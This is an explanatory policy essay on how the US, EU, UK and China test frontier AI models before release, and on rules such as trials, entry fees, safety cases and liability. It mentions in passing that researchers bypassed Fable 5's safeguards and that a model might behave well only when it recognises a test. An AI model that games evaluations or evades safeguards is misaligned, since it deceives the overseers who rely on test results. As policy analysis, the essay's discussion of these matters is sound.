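Governments differ in whether they need a developer's permission to test its models. The European Union and China can legally require information about a model, while Britain can only ask for it. The United States mostly asks too, but in June 2026 it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and the company took both offline.

To enforce a minimum quality standard, officials would have to get access to the model, test it, compare the result with a stated threshold and block the release if the model fell short. Of the arrangements below, only China's includes all four steps before release, and its tests mostly cover what a chatbot writes.

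| Arrangement | What officials may see | Can they test it themselves? | Stated threshold | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Executive Order 14409 | Models that developers choose to share | Yes, for hacking ability | Classified | No |
| US: White House Accord | Nothing specified | No, companies hire auditors | Each company's own | No |
| US: export controls | Whatever they already have | The order of June 2026 did not depend on an agreed test | None published | Yes |
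| EU: AI Act | Documents, test results, the model and its source code | Yes | "Systemic risk", with no pass mark | Yes, but mainly after release |
| UK: AI Security Institute | What the developer agrees to show | Yes, by agreement | None | No |
| China: filing rules | The provider's security assessment and the service itself | Yes | Published percentages | Yes, for services to the public |

### American tests of hacking ability

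President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order directs several agencies to build a classified set of benchmarks for models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, decides how well a model must score on them to count as a "covered frontier model".

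A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

This threshold is different from a minimum quality standard. A model that crosses it is better at hacking, and the only consequence is that the government would like to see it early. The order sets no criteria for when such a model is safe enough to release. Its benchmarks measure only hacking skill, so a well-behaved model and a deceptive one with equal skill would get the same classification.

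Developers would share their models at most thirty days ahead, so a developer that shared its model only two days ahead would also count as taking part. Thirty days is long enough for several tests like METR's time horizon, but not for an investigation like the one METR spent eleven weeks on at Anthropic.

This order doesn't let officials block a model's release based on their findings. Under Section 3(c), it can't be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short.

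Developers have reasons to hesitate about taking part. The Congressional Research Service expects that those who do may face closer questioning about how they built and trained their models and what they found when they tried to break them. It also notes that attackers would have a reason to target the federal systems that stored the answers. METR's two security scares show that this worry about security is reasonable even when the evaluator is careful.

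The agencies met their August deadline for designing the voluntary framework, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported. But the White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). A day earlier, a coalition of advocates had asked Trump to release it. They argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a federal framework for reviewing frontier AI must be public. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation.)

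Keeping the tests themselves secret is easy to defend. Developers could train on published questions, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, and attackers could learn from realistic hacking exercises. But neither reason applies to the review procedure. The government could publish how long a review lasts, who sees the results and what officials do when a model worries them, without revealing any test questions.

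Secret benchmarks also make mistakes harder to find. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, while no outside expert can catch an error. Errors can last a long time even in a public benchmark, as they did in SWE-bench Verified.

The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the government for money rather than on developers. Several work for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they could more easily resist pressure from Anthropic or OpenAI than from the NSA. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

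The government also wants to use the models it tests. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum requires the systems they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. That is closer to a quality standard than anything in the order, but it applies only to what the government adopts, so an agency's refusal to buy a model doesn't prevent anyone else from using it.

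### A testing centre with $10 million

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave civilian officials access to models before and after release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to share early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

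CAISSI receives $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts this at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its evaluation work with Accenture. If each specialist cost CAISSI $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, its entire budget would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing power.

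The centre has also struggled to keep a director. The Commerce Department hired one in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since.

By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. Those reports let outsiders compare the government's results with a developer's own or with AISI's. Without them, the public may not hear about serious faults CAISI finds, and outside researchers can't point out when it misses one.

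CAISSI's independence is in doubt too. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

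Critics quoted in the November report fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that a tiny agency might gain money and influence from being closer to the president. Both could happen. More money would make CAISSI's tests better, but a developer that failed one could still appeal to the politicians the testers report to, and a developer out of favour might wonder whether it had failed for political reasons.

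The same report compares AI testing with car safety. Government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards. American officials have some access to frontier models and some ability to test them, but they have no comparable system for publishing results or setting national standards.

### Promises to hire an auditor

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed what the White House calls an accord. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that each company promised four layers of checks.

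The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team makes sure this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the monitoring independently. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The monitoring goes further than most laws by covering training as well as deployment, so the auditor could examine models that the company never releases. But the auditor reports to the board, and the accord as reported gives the government no right to read the results. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

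In early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. Each is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to hold the first board review by then.

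The auditor may therefore arrive a month before there is anything definite to audit against. It then has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", by a standard the company sets itself. If a company required its filter to stop half of all requests for help with a chemical weapon, the auditor could truthfully report that a filter stopping 55% was operating as intended.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. Each company also chooses its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system.

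Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, under SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers will then no longer be able to quietly drop the audit when it becomes inconvenient.

An annual audit is still too infrequent to keep up with model releases. Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview in April 2026, released Mythos 5 in June and followed it with Mythos 5.2 in November. An auditor who visited every January would have seen none of these models before its release. The audit could usefully establish whether Anthropic's procedures were sound and whether its staff followed them, but a regulator couldn't use it to approve a particular model.

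### The order that took Fable and Mythos offline

The American government stopped two frontier models before it had finished its testing framework. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By that weekend the Commerce Department had ordered the company to prevent foreign nationals from using them, and ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that Anthropic had withdrawn both to comply.

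*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the models worldwide and called the order disproportionate, although the order applied only to foreigners. Americans probably lost access too because a company that serves the public online can't easily check every user's citizenship.

Officials had reportedly found ways past the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic said in a statement that the government had not given it specific details of the national security concern (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*).

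The Commerce Department lifted the controls less than three weeks later. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that the company still hadn't been told the reason for the controls.

If the reason was that people could bypass the safeguards, that can't have been the whole standard. Gray Swan's contestants bypassed the safeguards of even the most resistant model, so a regulator that refused every model with bypassable safeguards would have to refuse them all. A usable threshold would have to specify how much effort the bypass takes or how dangerous the resulting help is, and Anthropic had apparently been told neither.

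The order also treated Fable and Mythos alike, although they are different systems. A flaw in Fable's classifiers would be a good reason to withdraw Fable, but officials would learn nothing new from it about the copies of Mythos that never had those classifiers. If officials were instead worried about the underlying model's hacking skill, repairing Fable's classifiers might not have satisfied them. Anthropic couldn't be sure what to fix without knowing which concern officials had.

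Executive Order 14409 was ten days old at the time, and its ban on compulsory licensing did not help Anthropic. The ban limits how agencies may read one section of the order, and another section preserves their existing legal powers, including export control.

Anthropic would also have had difficulty challenging the decision in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual statute for such controls, exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for judicial review of agencies. If the Commerce Department relied on that act, Anthropic could not simply have asked a judge to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

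The government may still have been right. Officials who have just discovered a dangerous flaw may have good reason to act before they can write a full explanation, particularly if publishing it would help attackers find the flaw. A temporary block also needs less evidence than a permanent one. In the earlier example, the limit was 10% because a false pass does nine times as much harm as a false fail. If a short block does only a tenth as much harm as a lasting refusal, the limit falls to 0.1/9.1, or about 1.1%. This assumes that most of the damage would come before the developer could repair the flaw.

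But the government published no reason, so nobody outside it can tell whether it stopped a bad model or wrongly failed an acceptable one. Zafar notes that the restrictions followed the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The order of events does not show that one caused the other, and the reports about the safeguards suggest a different motive. Other developers also learned little about how to avoid the same treatment, although teaching companies what they have to do is a large part of a standard's purpose.

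### What Brussels can demand

The European Union has broader written powers over frontier models than any other Western government. Its AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk large enough to affect the whole European market or public safety, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission can find out that a model exists before anyone outside the company uses it.

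The Commission's AI Office can then demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance with the Act. If that information isn't enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to give them access, which can include the source code. These rights cover most of the access that METR gets at Anthropic by invitation, and developers can't withdraw them.

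The Commission can also tell a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw it. The Act calls these instructions "requests". A developer that ignores one, or refuses access for an evaluation, can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times New York's maximum for a first violation.

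Under the Act, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments mainly to delay separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment, but it did not propose postponing this date.

The Act does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. Developers submit their Model Reports when they put a model on the market, so officials usually start reviewing a model after people are already using it. A company that runs its own model can still switch it off, as Anthropic showed in June, but developers can't recall published weights that others have already copied.

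The Act also sets no pass mark. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". This is a reasonable compromise between requiring proof of safety and requiring proof of danger, since officials can act before anyone is harmed. But a developer can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice and dispute the benchmark, the judge model or the number of trials. The powers are only four months old, and no one knows how much of the evaluation evidence the court would accept.

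### British testers wait for an invitation

Britain, by contrast, has more technical skill than legal power. If CAISI's $10 million is one-eighth of AISI's budget, the British institute has about $80 million a year. Its simulated networks, replay of the July incident and tests of safeguards are some of the most informative government work on frontier models. But AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

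AISI can test models only as long as developers agree. In September, Anthropic refused to submit its latest model, two months after AISI's tests had exposed the worst behaviour anyone had seen from Mythos 5. The refusal may have had nothing to do with those findings, since the US government asked that month to test models first and Anthropic might not have had time for both. Even so, a regulator that needs permission to test may lose it just after finding something serious.

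If developers give American testers priority, British testers may get a model only days before release, or after it. They would still learn about its faults and could warn the public, but they would have much less chance of persuading the developer to fix those faults before release.

A decision in one country also affects people in others, who may have no say in it. When the US government objected to Fable 5, users in London and Berlin lost access too. If it had accepted a faulty model, those users would have been exposed to the fault. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November, acknowledges that frontier models cross borders and that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. At present, a government that distrusts another's testing can do little except repeat the tests, and only if the developer allows it.

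### China's ninety per cent rule

Chinese regulators set a pass mark that some generative AI services must meet before release. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it can lawfully offer the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, these services include general-purpose chatbots.

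China's cybersecurity standards committee published requirements in February 2024, and a national standard that built on them took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 requirements, providers must compile at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

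Two more tests discourage a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. Each sample has at least 300 questions.

A sample of 1,000 answers is large enough to apply the 90% threshold with few errors, even to models only two percentage points away from it. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88% would pass about 3% of the time, while one with a true rate of 92% would pass about 99% of the time.

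The test works because the standard lets a model give unacceptable answers to as many as one question in ten and still pass. Even a perfect record on the same 1,000 questions would not rule out a failure rate of 0.2%, so the method offers little protection against a rare answer that helps somebody build a weapon.

Assessment is also easier because the state decides what counts as a correct answer. Assessors only have to check whether a reply about a political leader is permissible, not whether it is true or useful, and they can use an official list to do so. Nobody can supply a similar list for judging whether a model would sabotage its developer's research. China therefore shows that a government can enforce a numerical standard for AI before release, but a clear threshold doesn't ensure that the standard is a good one, and much of what China measures is political conformity.

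The provider writes the question bank, so it can train its model on the questions. Officials also put batches of their own questions to companies' models during the review, the Financial Times reported in 2024, which reduces this problem. The measures don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so Chinese regulators have the same blind spot as American and European regulators.

### What each proposal asks a regulator to prove

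The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether voluntary testing is enough. One bill it mentions, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, favours mandatory vetting for frontier models.

Mandatory vetting would close the largest gap in Executive Order 14409, which is that developers can decline, but it would not set a threshold for how good a model must be. Its supporters have to assume that officials can tell before release which models are good enough, and this assumption is safer for some faults than for others. Officials could use existing tests to identify a model that cheats on half its tasks. If a model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test, they would have to decide whether to allow its release despite that doubt.

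Governments would also need far more people. If CAISSI had 33 specialists and did nothing else, it could run about 13 investigations at once on the scale of METR's at Anthropic, which covered a single question. Covering four questions at each of six companies would take 24 investigations. These rough numbers suggest that without a much larger budget, even a law requiring thorough vetting would result largely in officials reading what developers sent in.

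Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body. This approach would rely less on the government's own ability to observe quality, because the people who know most about frontier models would write the thresholds and could update them when a benchmark was no longer useful.

Paying assessors from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would also be better than having each developer hire its own auditor. But a common fund only removes the pressure on individual assessors. Developers could still agree on a lower pass mark if they all wanted one. American stockbrokers fund a comparable body, FINRA, which a government agency supervises. An agency supervising an AI standards body would need enough expertise to notice when the pass mark was too low, which is part of the problem the standards body was supposed to solve.

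Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

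The draft requires danger to be verifiable as well as observable, because officials would have to convince a judge before the harm occurred, with evidence that the developer's lawyers could attack. How strong that evidence must be would depend on how courts read "imminent" and "risk". If they required a catastrophe to be more likely than not, the law would in effect treat a false pass as no more harmful than a false fail, which is very hard to justify for a model that might help kill thousands of people.

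A regulator might well refuse Mythos 5 because of its conduct in AISI's July tests. But a court that first had to find an imminent catastrophe probably couldn't refuse it, since AISI found that the attacks had caused no real-world harm.

But the draft would have prevented the government from acting as it did in June. The Commerce Department would have had to give a judge its reasons, in private if necessary, and Anthropic could have responded to them. This would have protected developers and the customers who lost two models without an explanation.

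The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to government review because officials could use it arbitrarily. The June order is strong evidence for this concern. Without a published threshold, an official can block a model because it is dangerous, because a test was faulty or because its developer has offended someone, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applied. The objection is most persuasive where officials cannot measure quality well, because bad measurements give them more discretion.

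Published criteria and a right of appeal would address much of the concern about regulators' discretion, but somebody would still have to judge whether two prompts were equivalent or whether a model had recognised its test. If governments don't review models, those decisions stay with developers, who have their own reasons to favour release and currently don't have to publish binding criteria.

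## Which release rules work when quality is only partly visible?

A regulator that can't measure a model's quality well can still choose a rule that depends less on measuring it. Each rule below removes the need to find something out, but the regulator must still observe something else.

| Rule | What the regulator doesn't need to know | What it still has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage approval | How risky the developer thinks its model is | The results of a limited trial |
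| Entry fee and test | Which developers have good models | A test result with a known rate of false passes |
| Safety case | How to test for every danger | Gaps in the developer's argument |
| Procedural standard | How good the model is | Whether the developer followed the required steps |
| Compute threshold | What the model can do | How much computing went into training it |
| Liability | Anything before the harm | Who caused the harm and what it cost |

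### Try the model on a few people first

In two-stage approval, the regulator first either allows a full release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After the trial, it approves the model or makes the developer withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy is best in their economic model, where neither the regulator nor the developer knows how much harm a new AI model will do, and the developer is usually more optimistic.

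Suppose each of a million people would gain $100 from using a model. The regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is harmless and a 20% chance that each person's use does $1,000 of damage to others. The expected damage is $200 a person, which is more than the $100 gain, so the regulator shouldn't allow a full release yet.

A trial costs society an expected $100 per participant, but if it shows that the model is harmless, the regulator can release it to everyone. In the paper, a trial with *m* participants reveals whether the model is harmless with probability (*m*/*k*)^α, where *k* is the number of participants that would reveal it for certain and α is between 0 and 1. The trial is the best size when the value of the information from one more participant equals the damage from including them. If *k* is the whole population, α is ½, and the periods during and after the trial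 count equally, the best size is 160,000 people, which gives a 40% chance of revealing the answer. If the trial reveals nothing, the regulator still expects $200 of damage per person and withdraws the model.

The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes about the risk. The developer earns money from every participant while other people bear the damage, so it will use its full allowance of 160,000 participants whether it thinks the risk is 20% or zero.

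Taxes don't work as well because their effect depends on the developer's beliefs about the chance of harm. If the regulator charges for damage after it happens, a developer that sees only a 2% chance of harm expects to pay $20 a person instead of $200. It can charge customers up to $100, so it releases the model to everyone.

The regulator could instead charge $200 a person in advance, based on its own estimate. The optimistic developer would then run a trial, but with 240,000 people instead of 160,000, because it is more confident that the results will lead to a profitable release. To correct this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax for the developer's optimism, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A tax that took all the revenue from any trial of the wrong size would work, but it would amount to a cap on the number of users.

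The cap also works when a company doesn't have enough money to pay for the damage it causes, a problem that weakens taxes on actual damage. But the regulator still needs its own estimate of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that greatly overestimates the harm would block good models and still count as following the best policy.

### What the Mythos trial revealed

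Guerreiro and colleagues write that people often doubted that a company would restrict its own product to learn about the risks. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as evidence that companies do. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

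Anthropic gave a different main reason for the restriction, which was to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar model. That purpose limits what the trial could reveal, because a company trying to help defenders chooses trustworthy participants, while a regulator trying to predict the effects of a public release needs to know what untrustworthy people would do.

The trial produced strong evidence of the model's skill. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported on 22 May that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. People checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and serious.

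None of this showed whether filters could keep that skill from criminals. Anthropic planned to test its new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, so it would learn about the skill from one model and the safeguards from another. The public release of Fable 5 in June combined the skill and the safeguards on a large scale.

The paper also assumes that everyone sees the trial's results. Glasswing's partners at first had to keep their findings confidential, though Anthropic later let them publish, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Anthropic still withheld most details because publishing a flaw before its repair helps attackers. Open-source maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company was just telling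 people to trust it. Both concerns are reasonable, and a regulator could address them by reading the details in confidence.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group outside the trial had been using Mythos Preview without permission since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's habits. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. In the paper, damage rises in proportion to the number of users, but a single hostile user of a model that can break into operating systems might do more damage than all the others together.

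Anthropic made the second-stage decision itself. It wrote in its May update that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5. Anthropic says it doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch, so the safeguards may well have improved enough. But there was no published threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had become stronger or Anthropic had become more willing to accept the risk.

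### Withdrawn, repaired and approved

The American government then made its own second-stage decision by using export controls to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

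Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws. Many weaker models could find them, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the researchers had found a way past the filter, but it gave them little they couldn't have got from other models. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

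Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic says government researchers tested the new safeguards and the ones in place when the government ordered the restrictions, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

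The episode shows that officials can reverse the release of a model that runs on its developer's computers. It also shows that a public signal has little use unless people agree on how to interpret it. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks on four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A regulator could set a threshold on this scale. But the first criterion compares the jailbreak with other available models, so the same jailbreak would get a lower score each time those models improved, even if it were just as dangerous.

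### Rare harm and permanent releases

A trial is a poor way to learn about rare catastrophes. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model causes an average of one catastrophe per ten million uses, and an 80% chance that it never causes any. If a trial of a million uses passes without a catastrophe, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only from 20% to about 18%, because a dangerous model would get through such a trial about 90% of the time.

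Reducing the chance to 1% would take about 32 million uses without a catastrophe. In a trial that long, a dangerous model would cause, on average, three of the catastrophes the trial is meant to prevent. The regulator would do better to look for near misses, such as dangerous answers caught by a filter, because these are more common and do less damage.

The same problem appears in Guerreiro and colleagues' formula. If the possible damage in the earlier example rises from $1,000 to $10,000 a person, the best trial shrinks from 160,000 people to about 440, and its chance of revealing the answer drops from 40% to about 2%. The regulator would then almost certainly learn nothing and withdraw the model. This may be the right decision, but the trial would contribute very little to it.

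The assumption that the regulator can reverse a release fails when a developer publishes the model's weights. In the paper, the regulator can only allow or forbid an irreversible release, because anything it learns afterward comes too late. In practice, the developer could still run a trial by offering the model as a service before publishing the weights. But customers of the service would use the model with its safeguards, which people who downloaded the weights could remove. Before approving publication, the regulator would need testers to try removing the safeguards.

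### Make weak models unprofitable to submit

Trials are most useful when neither the developer nor the regulator knows how good a model is. When the developer does know, the regulator can try to make applying worthwhile only for developers whose models comply. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is possible.

In one scheme, a developer pays a fee to enter the market, and test results determine how much its licence allows it to earn, up to a cap. The rule works perfectly if developers expect to earn more than the fee with a compliant model but not with a non-compliant one. In the simplest version, a developer earns the full cap if its model passes and nothing if it fails, so the chance that a non-compliant model passes must be no higher than the fee divided by the cap.

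Suppose the fee is $5 million and the cap is $100 million, so a non-compliant model must have at most a 5% chance of passing. To comply, a model must answer more than 85% of requests acceptably. With a test of 1,000 requests, the pass mark has to be about 86.9%.

| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing | Expected earnings | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.7% | $0.7 million | Stays out |
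| 85% | 5% | $5 million | Gains nothing by entering |
| 86% | 22% | $22 million | Enters |
| 90% | over 99% | almost $100 million | Enters |

The developers know the true rates in the first column, though the regulator doesn't, and they use them to decide whether to apply. The burden of proof is on the developers because one that applies without expecting to pass can expect to lose its fee.

Now suppose a model's true accuracy has to exceed 85% in both medicine and law, with a separate test for each. A model with a true accuracy of 86% in both complies. But it passes each test only 22% of the time and both less than 5% of the time, so its developer would expect to earn about $4.7 million and would stay out. Lowering the pass marks would bring it in, but would also bring in a noncompliant model that was almost perfect at law and only reached 85% in medicine.

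Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect rule exists only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. A single minimum average meets this condition, because mixing two models that score below 85% always gives a score below 85%. Setting separate minimums for two subjects violates it. One model might score 99% on medicine and 81% on law, and another the reverse. Each fails one requirement, but a service that sends each request to one of them at random scores 90% on both. If the regulator refuses such mixtures, it also has to refuse a compliant single model that gives the same results.

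This is awkward because, as discussed earlier, separate minimums protect people better than an average does. Singh and colleagues suggest using a weighted average, which restores the perfect rule but loses the extra protection. Longer tests would also partly help. With 10,000 requests in each test and the pass marks reset to match, the 86% model would pass both about 78% of the time, and its developer would enter.

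The scheme worked in a small experiment with image classifiers that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by using the background. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, a model that often relied on the background couldn't earn back the fee, while one trained to rely less on the background reached the cap.

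Frontier models are a harder case. If passing is worth $10 billion and the false-pass rate is 5%, the fee has to exceed $500 million to deter developers of substandard models, and many honest developers couldn't pay that. With a fee of $5 million, the false-pass rate has to be below 0.05%. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may pass almost every time, in which case a fee that honest developers would pay wouldn't deter its developer.

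### Make the developer argue its case

A safety case is a developer's argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The regulator then looks for gaps in the argument instead of designing a test for every danger.

For Fable 5, the main claim might be that the model won't give criminals much help with hacking. Three smaller claims could support it: the filters stop most dangerous requests, whatever gets past them is no more useful than existing tools, and Anthropic can quickly fix new holes. Amazon's report was evidence against the first of these, and Anthropic replied with evidence for the second. If Anthropic had filed a safety case before release, officials could have seen which part of the argument the report weakened and whether the rest held without it.

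The developer chooses the evidence for its safety argument, and a reader may not notice what is missing. METR found that one of Anthropic's risk reports supported a probably correct conclusion with a poor argument, but METR could compare the report with its own test results. A regulator without such results can easily approve an unsafe model because the argument for it is well written.

Safety cases have failed in this way before. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review in 2009 concluded that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the design flaws behind the fire.

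### Check the steps instead of the result

A procedural standard requires the developer to take certain steps, such as testing the model without its filters, hiring outside attackers or searching its own records for incidents. The regulator only has to check whether the developer took each step, rather than judge the model. Whether a step was taken is also much easier to prove to a court than the model's quality.

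A developer can follow every step in a release process and still release a dangerous product. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes a case from 1937, when the American company S.E. Massengill made a liquid version of a common drug for throat infections. The company's laboratory approved the liquid after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people.

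Required procedures also go out of date, as a rule requiring SWE-bench Verified would have. A rule that only required "appropriate tests" would last longer, but the regulator would have to judge which tests were appropriate. Procedural standards are most useful for steps that remain valuable whatever the model, such as keeping complete records and saving the exact version that the testers used.

### Count the computing power

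Compute thresholds are the easiest of these rules to apply. Before a training run begins, the developer can estimate how many arithmetic operations it will take, and the regulator can later check the estimate against the number of chips and how long they ran. The regulator doesn't need to test the model or trust the developer's opinion of it.

But the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor measure of its quality. Fable and Mythos share their weights, so they took exactly the same amount to train, yet one is far more useful to a hacker. More computing usually makes a model more capable, which can make it more dangerous, but it can also allow more safety training. A regulator can therefore use the threshold to decide which models to examine, but not which ones to approve.

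A compute threshold becomes less accurate over time, even for that purpose. If better methods make training four times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about 6 × 10²³ in two years, and a developer could build an equally capable model far below the threshold. Lowering the threshold every year would cover that model, but also many harmless ones. *Certified Safe*, which proposes using a compute threshold to decide which models need a licence, lists this among the main difficulties of its plan.

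### Make the developer pay afterwards

Liability requires the least advance knowledge from regulators. The developer decides when its model is good enough, and a court orders it to pay if the model harms someone. In theory, a developer that expects to pay for all the harm will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions no regulator would have thought of.

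Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability is better when companies know more about their risks than the regulator does, and it costs less to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation is better when companies couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, or when they might escape a lawsuit.

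For an everyday fault, such as a model that miscalculates customers' refunds, liability seems to work well on all four criteria. The developer knows its product, the losses are small enough for it to pay, and the customer can show what went wrong.

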